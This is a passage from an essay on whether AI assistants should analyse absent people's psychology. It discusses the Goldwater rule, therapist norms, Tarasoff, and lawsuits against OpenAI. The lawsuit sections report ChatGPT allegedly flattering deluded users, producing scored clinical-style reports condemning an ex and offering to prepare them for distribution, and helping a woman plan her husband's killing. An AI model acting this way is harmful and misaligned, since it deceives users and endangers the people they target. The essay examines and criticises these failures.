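Consent matters least in her case. Section 7.3 requires authorisation only for a public statement, so a psychiatrist who privately concludes that a senator is paranoid does not break the rule unless she says so publicly. The rule therefore does not support the idea that forming an opinion of someone requires their permission. It is more relevant to request 4, where the user wants a scored report on an ex to send to her relatives.

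In 1964, the association worried most about losing public trust. Psychiatrists had used their medical authority to support one side in an election, and readers couldn't tell their clinical findings from their political preferences. Herbert Sacks, the association's president in 1998, similarly complained that the "psychobabble" in media coverage of President Clinton's marriage undermined psychiatry as a science.

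An assistant doesn't belong to a profession, so it can't bring one into disrepute, but it does use a profession's vocabulary. The husband who took a printout to couples therapy was relying on the term "narcissistic personality disorder" to sound like more than an insult, which it does because clinicians have tried to give it a definite meaning. If assistants apply the term to anybody's difficult ex, it will be less useful to the people who have the disorder and to those who treat them. This harm comes from the practice as a whole, and it would be hard to show that any one private answer adds much to it.

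That leaves accuracy, which matters as much in private as in public. Even so, defenders of the rule have made exceptions. In 2008 the psychiatrist Richard Friedman wrote that it would be unethical to say, without having examined Eliot Spitzer, that the former governor of New York had a narcissistic personality. In the same article he defended Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who had told Congress that Saddam Hussein was a malignant narcissist. Three years later Friedman applied the same label to Muammar Qaddafi.

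*The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* objects that diagnosis from a distance was no more reliable for Hussein than for Spitzer, and that a mistake about Hussein could have done more damage. Friedman's best answer is that Congress had to decide how to deal with Hussein whether or not he agreed to an examination. But that answer implies that a sufficiently important decision can justify an opinion based on poor evidence, even without an examination. A woman deciding whether it is safe to stay with her partner could make the same argument for getting an opinion about him.

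By 2017 Post was calling the rule "a masterpiece of contradictions". Psychiatric News' *Session on Goldwater Rule Elicits Diverse Reactions From Participants* (2017) reports that at the same meeting Paul Appelbaum, a former president of the association, defended it as a valuable part of psychiatric ethics.

### Whether an interview is the best evidence

Clinicians diagnose people they have never met more often than the Goldwater Rule would suggest. Insurance reviewers do it from files, and expert witnesses do it in malpractice cases after a patient's suicide. Biographers have diagnosed Gandhi and T. E. Lawrence. A well-known comparison of British and American psychiatry relied on filmed interviews, and American psychiatrists once had to diagnose a patient from a videotape to become board-certified. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* uses these examples to argue that a valid diagnosis doesn't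 require a personal examination.

Some of the arguments for diagnosing people without examining them are weak. An interviewer had already examined the patients on film. Insurers diagnose people from files partly to save money, and the practice doesn't show that they do it well. The criticism of interviews is more persuasive. Patients try to make a good impression, leave things out and explain away what they did, which is why a thorough assessment also draws on records and on what other people report.

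In 2018, the psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam made a more scientific version of this case, arguing that the rule was outdated and rested on doubtful assumptions. An interview, they argued, isn't always the best source of evidence and often adds little to a long public record and the reports of people who know the person. Vazire's findings about self-knowledge support their argument, since an arrogant person may not admit to being arrogant, even to a skilled interviewer.

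Defenders can reply that a diagnosis takes more than a list of traits. An examination may uncover a drug, a thyroid disorder or a recent bereavement that explains the behaviour. It also lets the psychiatrist find out whether the traits cause the person distress or impair their life, as a diagnosis of personality disorder requires. But Allen Frances, who wrote the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, made that judgement about Trump without examining him. He said in 2017 that Trump didn't meet the criteria, however narcissistic he seemed, because the traits did not cause him distress or impairment.

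The critics have the stronger argument when there is extensive evidence about a person, but that doesn't help a user who describes her ex. In place of an interview, they would accept a large body of evidence from sources that a researcher can check against one another. For his profile of Hussein, Post had several biographies and had interviewed people who knew him. The assistant has only one person's recollections, and in the illustrative figures given earlier, the disorder was improbable even when the description was fair. A complete chat history would be better evidence because it contains the ex's own words, although only those addressed to her.

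### The psychologists' standard

Under Standard 9.01 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may give opinions about a person's psychological characteristics only after an examination adequate to support them. The rule applies to opinions about anyone, famous or not, whether given in public or in private.

The standard has two exceptions. If an examination isn't practical despite reasonable efforts, the psychologist has to document those efforts, explain how the missing information probably affects the reliability of the opinion, and limit the conclusions accordingly. If the work is a record review, consultation or supervision that doesn't call for an examination, the psychologist has to say so and identify the sources. For instance, a psychologist who has seen only the mother in a custody dispute can report her findings about the mother, but can't present the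 mother's complaints about the father as findings about him.

This wording comes from the code that the American Psychological Association adopted in 2002 and has since amended. The association has been revising the whole code, and in August 2025 its task force was still working through more than 2,650 comments on a draft. Under that draft, only the standards would be enforceable, not the broader principles that accompany them.

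For an assistant, Standard 9.01 is a better model than the Goldwater rule. It applies to private individuals, and it lets psychologists conclude only as much as their information supports. An assistant following it would tell the user in request 3 that it has only her account, and would describe what her ex reportedly did without diagnosing him. It would also be cautious about the user herself, since reading a journal isn't an examination either.

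The standard fits AI assistants imperfectly because its exception for impractical examinations is meant for psychologists who tried to examine the person. An assistant can question the user but can almost never examine the other person, so it would rely on the exception every time. A psychologist who worked like that would eventually have to ask whether she should be giving such opinions at all. An assistant can also produce a disclaimer without effort. If it writes that it can't diagnose anyone and then matches a user's ex to seven symptoms, it ignores the purpose of the standard despite following its form.

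### The therapist and the absent spouse

Therapists often talk about people they have never met. A client who is unhappy in her marriage will describe her husband, and a therapist who declined to discuss him would be of little use to her. The therapist will probably form her own view of him too. Professional norms restrict how far she presents that view as knowledge.

Jess Cleeves, a clinical social worker, describes how therapists get round the restriction. They say they aren't diagnosing the partner, who isn't their client, but that he does seem to have traits of some disorder. Cleeves (2023), in *How Individual Therapists Can Accidentally Harm Relationships*, calls this "absurd". Cleeves thinks a therapist who sees only one spouse often gets much less than half the picture. The therapist doesn't see the husband or how the couple behave together, which neither spouse could fully describe.

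Sympathy makes the problem worse. Therapists are trained to take a client's experience seriously and tend to feel protective of her. Cleeves explains the result using Stephen Karpman's "drama triangle", in which the therapist becomes the rescuer, the client the victim and the husband the persecutor. She recommends treating both spouses as capable adults, on the principle of "no angels, no devils", and asking questions that don't suggest an answer.

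Family therapists have older methods for this. The psychiatrist Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy held that a therapist is accountable to everyone the therapy may affect, including relatives who never attend. He called his method multidirected partiality, which means taking each person's side in turn rather than staying neutral. A group of family therapists in Milan developed circular questioning, in which the therapist asks one family member how the others see things. A therapist alone with a wife can do something similar by asking what her husband would say about their quarrel if he were in the room.

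These techniques correct many clients' tendency to blame themselves or their partner. According to *A research-driven flowchart to approach change in couples*, people often start couple therapy this way, and the therapist tries to show each of them what their behaviour communicates to the other. In the paper's example, Aiden comes across as uninterested and Alex as contemptuous. Neither description is a diagnosis, and each partner can work on how they come across.

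A therapist can be fair to the husband without trying to save the marriage. *Couple therapy in the 2020s* reports that therapists now think divorce can be good as well as painful, and seek a balanced position on whether a couple should stay together. An assistant could likewise help a woman plan to leave her husband without telling her what is wrong with him.

### When therapists take sides

William Doherty and Steven Harris, who study family therapy at the University of Minnesota, examined in 2022 how well therapists live up to this. They surveyed a national convenience sample of people who had taken relationship problems to an individual therapist. They asked whether the therapist had suggested that the partner would never change, had bad motives or had a diagnosable disorder, that the relationship was doomed or beyond repair, or that leaving was the best option. Such remarks were common,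 and clients who reported more of them also reported worse outcomes for the relationship. Their therapy also ended sooner.

In *Keeping or Ending Commitments, Excerpted from The Ethical Lives of Clients*, Doherty describes a woman named Monica whose husband, Rob, wanted a divorce. Rob was religious and had been strait-laced, but he had begun to behave completely out of character. After two sessions, Monica's highly regarded therapist suggested that she go ahead with the divorce. Monica objected that she and Rob had been married a long time and had young children.

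Doherty and Harris later worked with a colleague on a similar survey of 270 people who had been in couple therapy, where the therapist hears from both sides.

| What clients said their couple therapist had done | Share of clients |
|---|---|
| Proposed individual therapy instead of couple therapy | 28% |
| Told one partner that the other had a personality problem that was harming the marriage | 14% |
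| Told the couple they were incompatible | 11% |
| Said that he or she could not help them | 10% |
| Suggested that the relationship was probably beyond repair | 10% |
| Called divorce or separation the best or most realistic option | 10% |

40% of the clients reported at least one of these statements. The most common was a proposal of individual therapy, which is sometimes good advice, so the 40% figure overstates the problem. The 14% who recalled a remark about one partner's personality are more relevant. Clients who reported more kinds of undermining statement tended to find the therapy less helpful, but the correlation was weak (about −0.25).

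Neither survey can show that the remarks caused the damage. Therapists may be most pessimistic about couples who are already close to separating, and clients whose relationship ended may remember the therapist's pessimism better than those whose relationship survived. In the later survey, online volunteers recalled conversations that could have taken place years earlier, and the researchers had no transcripts. But even if memory has exaggerated the numbers, licensed therapists still seem to take sides, so it would be unfair to compare assistants only with therapists who behave as textbooks say they should.

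### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

Therapists can also have a duty to people they have never met. In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from abroad. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

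Her parents sued, and in 1976 the state's supreme court ruled on the case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. It held that if a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist has to take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that patients who couldn't rely on confidentiality would avoid treatment or hold things back, and that more violence would result.

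Some clinicians who want to speak out about President Trump appeal to this case. The psychiatric association answers that the duty comes from treating the dangerous person, which these clinicians haven't done (Geddry, 2026, *No Diagnosis Required*). The clinicians reply that they are making a moral argument, not claiming a legal obligation.

*Tarasoff* gives therapists no reason to analyse absent people, because the psychologist had to judge only whether Poddar was dangerous, and he could do that without knowing anything about Tarasoff's personality. The nearest case for an assistant is a user who asks why he can't stop imagining hurting his ex. His question is entirely about himself, but his ex has more at stake in the answer than if he had asked for a profile of her personality. An assistant that considered other people's interests only when a user asked for an analysis of them would overlook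 hers.

In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the legal scholar Ryan Calo says that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt has to warn them, and that "one wonders" whether the same would be appropriate when people use a chatbot in place of a therapist. Such a duty would be hard to apply to chatbots in practice. Poddar's psychologist had met him and could ask more questions, while an assistant may not know who the user is, whom he is talking about or whether he is writing a novel. A company with hundreds of millions of users would also report many harmless people even if its system rarely made mistakes. But these difficulties are not a reason for the assistant to ignore the danger when it replies.

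### What carries over to an assistant

Assistants already do a good deal of what therapists do. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of forensic psychiatry, cites survey data suggesting that more Americans may get mental health support from ChatGPT than from any other provider. ChatGPT has no licence to lose, and when a user complains about her husband, no supervisor asks what his side of the story might be. In 2025 the news site 404 Media found chatbot characters on Character AI and Meta AI that claimed to be licensed therapists and made up degrees and licence numbers.

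One could argue that professional norms don't apply to an AI assistant because it is only a well-read friend. A friend without a licence can say that someone's ex sounds like a narcissist without answering to an ethics committee.

But few friends would list the diagnostic criteria, match each one to something they had been told and write up the result like a clinical report. An assistant can do that in seconds, and its answer looks like it came from someone who has assessed the ex, though nobody has. Professions restrict what their members say partly because people will rely on it, and people rely on assistants too.

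The 2017 version of the Goldwater rule would still be far too broad for an assistant. It covers any remark about a person's mood, behaviour or speech that draws on professional knowledge. An assistant has learned a great deal of psychology and can't easily set it aside, so under the rule it could not tell a woman that her boyfriend's text sounds tired. A psychiatrist who follows the rule stays silent about a few hundred famous people but still discusses her patients' husbands, whereas an assistant would have to stay silent about nearly everyone its users care about.

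The norms that transfer best to AI assistants are those based on the therapist's situation rather than the profession. Anyone, licensed or not, who hears about a marriage from one spouse has limited evidence and is liable to side with that spouse. An assistant can sensibly respond to this by asking what the absent person would say, separating reported conduct from conclusions about character, and saying what its opinion rests on. It may even find some of these easier than a therapist does, because it won't see the client look disappointed.

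An assistant ought to be more careful than a therapist in one respect, because it may have no chance to correct itself. A therapist who misjudges a client's husband may learn more in a later session and tell the client she was wrong. Many conversations with an assistant end after one answer, and the assistant never learns whether the user apologised to her husband or filed for divorce. A mistaken remark about him may be the last thing she reads on the subject, so the answer has to include any qualifications a therapist could have added later.

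Financial incentives complicate the comparison between therapists and AI assistants. Cleeves admits that therapists earn more when clients stay in pain, including from the extra sessions a divorce may require. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* argues that commercial chatbots have a similar problem, because training them on users' reactions rewards whatever keeps people talking. But therapists have a code that requires them to put the client first, and a board that can discipline them if they don't. Companies write most of the rules for their own assistants, although some American states have begun to restrict AI therapy by law.

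### Whether an assistant may name a disorder

In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, urges Congress to act and writes that a chatbot "should not diagnose or suggest conditions such as anxiety or depression". He thinks a product that does diagnose or treat people should meet the standards for medical devices, including review by the Food and Drug Administration.

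Whyte is worried about users who ask about themselves. His example is a fifteen-year-old who types questions at two in the morning that she has never asked aloud. So the most prominent medical demand for restraint doesn't depend on whether the analysis is of the user or of someone else, and it would forbid an assistant from telling a consenting adult that she might be depressed. Whyte would presumably object at least as much if the assistant said this about her husband.

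There is a good case for letting assistants name possible conditions to the user. Suppose a new mother keeps having horrifying thoughts of hurting her baby and believes they prove she is a monster. If an assistant tells her that unwanted thoughts like these are common, that they can be a symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder or postpartum depression, and that both are treatable, she has a reason to call a doctor and some idea of what to say. If it can only recommend that she see a professional, she may be too ashamed to go. Health leaflets name conditions for the same reason, and people don't take them as diagnoses.

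Whyte partly concedes the point when he writes that well-designed tools could "identify early warning signs and guide people toward care", and that care is often hard to get or afford. It is hard to see how a tool could explain what a warning sign indicates without suggesting a condition. A ban on telling people they have a disorder would be easier to defend than a ban on mentioning that they might have one.

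There is also some evidence that chatbots can help. A randomised trial published in 2025 found that Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did. But it is easy to do better than a waiting list, and Therabot is not a general-purpose assistant, so the trial is weak evidence that ChatGPT or Claude should suggest diagnoses. Many people will also read "this could be depression" as "this is depression", and a sycophantic model makes that more likely if the user already favours a diagnosis.

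The mother can take the suggestion to a doctor, who can begin an assessment by examining her and may reject it. The man who asks whether his ex is a narcissist will usually treat the answer as final, because nobody is going to examine her and he has no treatment to arrange. He may still want the label to explain a bad year, but it has to be accurate to do that, and the assistant can't tell whether it is.

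Some third parties are in a different position from the ex. A man may write that his 58-year-old wife has started losing her way on familiar roads and accusing him of hiding her purse. If an assistant tells him that these can be early signs of dementia, but that an infection or a side effect of medication can also cause them, it names possible conditions in someone who never asked. But he can then go with her to a doctor, and some of the possible causes are easier to treat early. The parent of a sixteen-year-old who has stopped eating has just as good a reason to be told that it may be an eating disorder.

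## When an analysis harms the person analysed and when it protects the user

The husband in the dementia example can take his wife to a doctor, so an assistant that names possible causes may well help her. If the same assistant tells a man that his former girlfriend is manipulative, he may forward the answer to her employer. The argument from harm is that third parties need extra protection because they suffer the harm from analyses they can't see, dispute or stop. The fullest public account of such harm comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI and so far gives only one side.

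### Doe v. OpenAI

On 9 April 2026 a woman identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Doe's *Complaint* (2026) describes her former boyfriend as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who, after months of using OpenAI's GPT-4o heavily, came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. She alleges that GPT-4o called his work a "remarkable breakthrough", told him he was "being watched and warned", and treated helicopters near his home as evidence of surveillance.

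In July 2025 she urged him to get help, and their emails are among the exhibits to the *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026). She wrote that she was "not here to armchair diagnose you". Since he trusted ChatGPT, she gave him a prompt to paste into it with one of his own emails, requesting a frank assessment of the writer's mental state "from a clinical psycholinguistic and cognitive neuroscience perspective". He replied that getting an outside opinion was naive and that ChatGPT now "scores me as a level 10 in sanity". He added that she had sent him the prompt before and that he had modified and used it.

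By then he had sent her psychological reports on both of them, writing that he did so because he cared about her. Doe alleges that ChatGPT generated dozens of reports, which became more elaborate over time. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another rated her on twelve dimensions and again gave her 26%, the equivalent of a D-minus. A third described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern" and covert psychological abuse. A fourth attributed the break-up to her shame about her mother and mentioned her sister's death.

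She says he sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. She also accuses him of faking her company email address, contacting her former employers and disclosing private medical information. At the end of December he left a voicemail threatening her with prison or injury. She alleges that on the same day he used ChatGPT to encode a message saying that she had disappeared and might be dead, and sent it to her and her relatives. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him there.

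According to Doe, OpenAI had already missed two chances to intervene. In August 2025 its automated system shut down the user's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". The company rejected his appeal, then reversed its decision the next day and apologised to him. While complaining about the interruption, he sent OpenAI a link to a report that gave Doe's full name. In November Doe reported him to OpenAI, citing a score of 31.2 out of 120, or 26%. OpenAI's support desk replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more and that he kept his access.

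Doe had not seen the chat logs when she sued. Her allegations rest on the documents he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, emails with OpenAI that he copied to her, and changes in his behaviour. The exhibits therefore show much of what ChatGPT wrote but very little of what he typed. He may have asked for an impartial assessment and received a hostile one, or he may have dictated the accusations and had the model format them. The titles of his chats are uncertain evidence too. "Fetal suffocation calculation" sounds like a plan to kill, but in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses from the exhibits that it referred to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women asphyxiates the fetus.

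Doe faults GPT-4o because it did not challenge the man's premise or "refuse to evaluate a real person based on one-sided accusations". Among other things, she wants the court to make OpenAI prohibit clinical or diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. Read literally, that would also prohibit what her own July prompt asked for, a clinical reading of an identifiable man's email. She meant him to run the prompt on himself and hoped it would persuade him to seek help. Her request and his had opposite purposes, but the proposed ban doesn't mention purpose.

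*ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give his chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with its support desk's November reply to Doe. The Decoder reports that the company agreed to block the account but rejected her other emergency requests, including requests to prevent him from opening new accounts and to tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT. OpenAI also argued that a court order cutting him off could violate his right to free speech. Volokh agrees that this is a serious concern, since the man wasn't a party to the case and had no chance to object.

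OpenAI said in a statement that it was reviewing the filing and had continued to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, de-escalate conversations and guide people towards real-world support (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). The allegations remain unproven, and public reports don't give the outcome of the May hearing, so it is unclear whether the suspension is still in force.

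### What made the reports so damaging

If Doe's account is true, several features of the reports made them worse than an ordinary unkind opinion, most obviously their clinical form. When a man tells his ex-girlfriend's friends that she is a liar, they can put it down to bitterness. These reports had abstracts, numbered sections and appendices. They listed an "Analytical AI Framework" as an author and claimed to use a citation style that doesn't exist, "Symbolic + Clinical APA hybrid". One of them states that a diagnostic label requires informed consent, a professional licence and direct examination of the subject. It condemns Doe by this standard for supposedly labelling her ex, and then, without any examination of her, finds her guilty of psychological abuse.

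The scores added false precision. A friend who hears "she lied to me" can ask what the lie was about, but a truthfulness score doesn't point to anything specific to ask about. Putting 96% next to 26% also makes it look as though a test had found one person in the quarrel at fault. No accepted test measures a former partner's integrity as a percentage, and it is hard to think of a user who needs such a number. An assistant could decline to give one and still discuss everything that happened.

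The reports became a problem for Doe when he circulated them. He had no authority over her, but some of the recipients did, going by her statement to OpenAI that they included managers and business associates. An assistant usually can't know where its answer will go, but one report ends with an offer to prepare "a PDF version for distribution". If the exhibit is genuine, the model itself raised the possibility of sending the report to others. The exhibits also carry a notice that the content "may be unverified or unsafe", but he evidently sent the reports anyway.

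The time it takes to write a letter used to limit how much a stalker could produce. Doe told OpenAI that automated tools let her ex produce material on a scale that would otherwise have been impossible. The repetition may have affected him as well as the people who received the reports. He wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken" and that its answers changed after "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". If that is accurate, he repeated the same claims until ChatGPT's answers agreed with him, and then took the agreement as a discovery.

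He was also losing touch with reality, which probably mattered more than the format. An angry man in good mental health who read that his ex scored 26% for integrity might send one email and be ashamed of it a week later, but a man who believes that an industry is persecuting him may treat the same score as proof that she has joined it.

ChatGPT allegedly failed in its analysis of him as well. He asked for the analysis, supplied the material and received the result, which met every condition supposed to make self-directed analysis safe. Yet "level 10 in sanity" may have done more harm than any score it gave Doe, because it gave him a reason to ignore everyone who told him to see a professional. Each rating also made the other more believable. If he was perfectly sane, her worry about him needed another explanation, and the reports attributed it to manipulation. A rule that restricted only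 what the model said about her would still have let it tell him he was perfectly sane.

### Harm from answers that stay private

An analysis can be dangerous even if the user never shows it to anyone. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT "told him his mother was surveilling him" (Fortune, 2025). If that is true, the model interpreted his mother's motives for him alone, without scores or a clinical layout.

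In another case that month, federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh cited ChatGPT's replies when they charged Brett Dadig, a podcaster, with stalking and threatening more than ten women in several states. According to the indictment, he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend, and said it had encouraged him to continue his podcast because attracting "haters" would make him money. The replies he reported were about him and his prospects, with little about the women. On that evidence, a rule against analysing third parties would have done little to protect the women, even though they were the ones in danger, as Tatiana Tarasoff was.

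These cases show that agreeing with a deluded or obsessive user can endanger other people. They don't show how often this happens, because lawsuits and prosecutions start from the worst outcomes among hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. They also don't show what the men would have done without ChatGPT. People formed paranoid beliefs about their relatives long before chatbots existed, and the chatbot may have gone along with a delusion more than it created one.

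Doe blames people at OpenAI as well as the model. Somebody decided to restore the account in August, and nobody acted on her report in November. She might still have had a stalker if the model had declined to write about her, but the company might have prevented many of the later documents by acting on her report, even if the model was still willing to write them. The harm argument is therefore partly an argument for better complaints procedures, which would also help people whom a user harasses without using psychological analysis.

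### Recognising abuse

The case for analysing someone who hasn't agreed to it is strongest in request 5, where the user's partner controls the money and the phone. The sociologist Evan Stark's *Coercive Control* (2007) argued that a pattern of isolation, surveillance and petty rules traps many abused women more than any single assault does. That pattern is hard to see from inside because each incident has an excuse: he only checks her phone because a former girlfriend cheated on him, or he keeps the bank card because she is bad with money. Someone who hears about all the incidents together may recognise the pattern she has been explaining away for years.

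She may have nobody else to ask, since controlling men often isolate their wives from friends. If an assistant tells her that it can't discuss someone who isn't present, it protects her husband's privacy but leaves her without help. It also repeats what he may be telling her at home, that their marriage is nobody else's business.

The assistant can instead tell her that, if things are as she describes, his control of her money and phone is a recognised form of abuse. It can also ask whether she is afraid of him and explain how to reach a domestic violence service. It should warn her that he may be able to read the conversation, because he controls the phone. It needn't explain why he behaves this way, and speculating about his childhood might encourage her to stay and try to cure him.

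Advising a woman to leave an abusive partner can be correct and still endanger her if the assistant says nothing more. In a study of eleven American cities published in 2003, Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared women killed by their partners with other abused women. They reported that the risk of being killed was about nine times higher for women who had separated from a highly controlling partner after living with him. Leaving may still be right, but the woman should plan it with someone who knows how to do it safely.

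People can also allege abuse falsely or believe in it wrongly. In November 2026 James Gates, a North Carolina man who survived an alleged poisoning the year before, sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports his claim that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusion that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that Gates described the chatbot as an "echo chamber", and that OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police.

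The allegation contains two separate failures. The second, helping to plan a killing, would be wrong however the husband had behaved, so it gives no reason to be cautious about using the word "abuse". The first does, if it happened. But a controlling husband would also say that his wife had imagined the abuse, and an assistant that heard from only one spouse couldn't tell whether it was real.

Doe's ex also presented himself as the victim, and ChatGPT wrote that she had gaslighted and abused him. So an assistant can't side with someone just because they use the language of abuse. It can ask what the other person did, and what would happen if the user said no to them or tried to leave. The woman in request 5 can answer that her partner would cut off her money. The complaints in the reports on Doe were mostly that she had said he was ill, contacted professionals about him and stopped replying.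 Those things might have hurt him, but people also stop replying when they are trying to get away from someone.

A man who falsely believes he is the victim can do a lot of damage with a forensic report. He can do little with a helpline number and advice to avoid contact, and his ex will be safer if he follows the advice. An assistant that is unsure who is abusing whom can therefore give the number and the advice to nearly anyone, while refusing to write the report for anyone.

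### Carers and parents

Doe's position in July 2025 resembled that of many relatives of people who are becoming ill. The man had written to her that he had feared for his life for 42 months, that his product would make two trillion dollars of annual revenue obsolete, and that he was finding strange patterns everywhere. Suppose she had described this to an assistant and asked what was going on. A useful assistant would tell her that beliefs like these can be signs of psychosis or mania, that drugs or a physical illness can also cause them, and that he needs an assessment soon. It would suggest acknowledging his fear without arguing about the conspiracy, and it would discuss her safety.

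As in the dementia example, the answer could lead to an examination. If she had sent the answer to his clients, she would have done to him much of what she says he did to her. The carer has a good reason to ask only as long as the analysis is a step towards care.

Families also need this kind of help after a diagnosis. A man whose brother has depression may take cancelled visits as rejection. If an assistant explains that depression often makes people withdraw, he may keep inviting his brother instead of giving up on him. The brother then benefits from an analysis he never requested. People who argue from harm can easily miss this benefit if they consider only what third parties can lose.

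A parent usually wants to know what to do next. A mother whose nine-year-old has begun refusing to go to school may assume that he is being defiant. An assistant can suggest that he may be anxious, bullied, or struggling to read or hear, and she can check each of these by talking to him, his teacher or a doctor. The same mother could instead ask for a statement, to use in a custody dispute, that her son's behaviour proves his father is toxic. This would resemble request 4, with her son's behaviour used as the evidence.

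### What a mistake costs

An assistant that waits for certainty will hardly ever warn anyone about abuse, while one that warns at the slightest sign will accuse many decent people. How sure it needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Take some invented numbers. Telling a user that her partner's behaviour is abusive is worth 10 if it is true and costs 2 if it is false, and saying nothing counts as zero. If p is the probability that the abuse is real, speaking is worthwhile when:

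10p > 2(1 − p)

That holds whenever p is above 2/12, or 1 in 6. In general, the threshold is the harm from a false label divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from a true one. If the user puts the label in a report and sends it around, and the harm from a false label is then 30, the threshold rises to 30/40, or 75%.

| What the assistant writes | Gain if the abuse is real | Cost if it isn't | Worthwhile above |
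|---|---|---|---|
| "This is abuse," to the user alone | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| "This can be a sign of abuse," with questions and a helpline | 8 | 0.5 | 6% |
| A label in a report for circulation | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| The same report, when sending it hardly protects the user | 2 | 30 | 94% |

The second row helps less when the suspicion is right, because a frightened user may need to hear the word "abuse", but it does little harm when the suspicion is wrong. On these figures, it is better than the flat statement when the probability of abuse is below about 43%. As the user supplies more detail, the assistant can reasonably become more direct. The last row is closer to request 4 than the third row is, because sending a report to her ex's relatives rarely makes a user safer.

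To judge a model against these thresholds, one needs to know both how many real cases it misses and how often it wrongly labels other cases. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether a partner is abusive, and 300 of them are living with abuse. A model that recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly labels 20% of the others will apply the label "abuse" to 270 people's relationships correctly and to 140 people's wrongly, so the label is right 66% of the time. That is easily accurate enough for a private warning, but not for a report that someone will circulate. A study that counted only missed cases would favour the model that applied the label most readily.

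In the earlier illustration, a fair description of a selfish ex left a 5.8% chance that she had narcissistic personality disorder. That is below even the 1 in 6 threshold, and the gain from a true label would be smaller than 10 because the relationship is over and the man doesn't need to escape it.

Rare disasters can change the thresholds a lot. Suppose that one false label in 1,000 leads to violence with a harm of 10,000. This raises the average harm of a false label by 10, to 12, and the threshold for the private warning from 17% to 55%. But failing to recognise real abuse can also end in a death. If a warning prevents one such death in every 1,000 real cases, the gain rises to 20 and the threshold falls to 37.5%. Someone who considers only the Gates lawsuit, or only the women who died after nobody recognised the danger, will get a very different answer from someone who counts both. An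 assistant should therefore look for signs that this particular user may be violent or deluded, instead of treating every frightened wife as though she might be.

### When the user has power over the other person

The calculation adds the user's gain to the other person's loss without considering who gains and who loses. That is tolerable in request 5, since the user stands to lose much more than her partner does from a private conversation. It is less tolerable in request 6, where a manager wants a profile of an employee from work messages. The manager saves some trouble if the profile is right, but if it is wrong, the employee may lose a promotion or a job without ever learning why.

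If a correct profile does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does 20 units of harm, a profile is worthwhile only if it is more than 95% likely to be correct. Research on inferring personality from writing suggests accuracy far below that. Work messages may be worse evidence than the interviews and posts in those studies, because people write more carefully to their bosses than to their friends.

The manager can also find out what he legitimately needs to know in better ways, such as looking at the employee's work or asking her what is wrong. An assistant can help him prepare for that conversation and point out that her short replies may reflect her workload or the way he writes to her. This involves some interpretation of her behaviour, but it leads to a discussion in which she can answer, whereas a profile lets him make the decision without hearing from her.

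The same question can call for a different response depending on whether the user has power over the person analysed. Suppose the employee asks why her manager praises her in private and humiliates her in meetings. She can't use the answer to discipline him, and she may need it to decide whether to complain, change teams or stop blaming herself. If the assistant misjudges him, he will probably never notice. Both she and the manager want an analysis of a colleague who hasn't agreed to it. If the assistant refused them both for that reason, she would lose far more than he would, because he could still call her into his office and ask.

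Assistants often can't verify who has the power. A user who describes himself as a bullied husband may be the one who holds the bank card, and Doe's ex described himself as the injured party throughout. Job titles and ages are usually easier to establish than what happens between a couple. When the user is plainly the employer, teacher or parent, the assistant can ask for a purpose that serves the other person or the job they share. When two adults have separated and each claims to be the victim, the assistant has less evidence, and the safest help is help that would do little harm if the user turned out to have more power.

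## What the law requires of users and providers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, usually exempts a woman who pastes her boyfriend's text message into an assistant, but it applies to the company that runs the assistant. Whether she asks about him or about herself doesn't change her legal position, but it does affect what the company may do.

### Where private use ends

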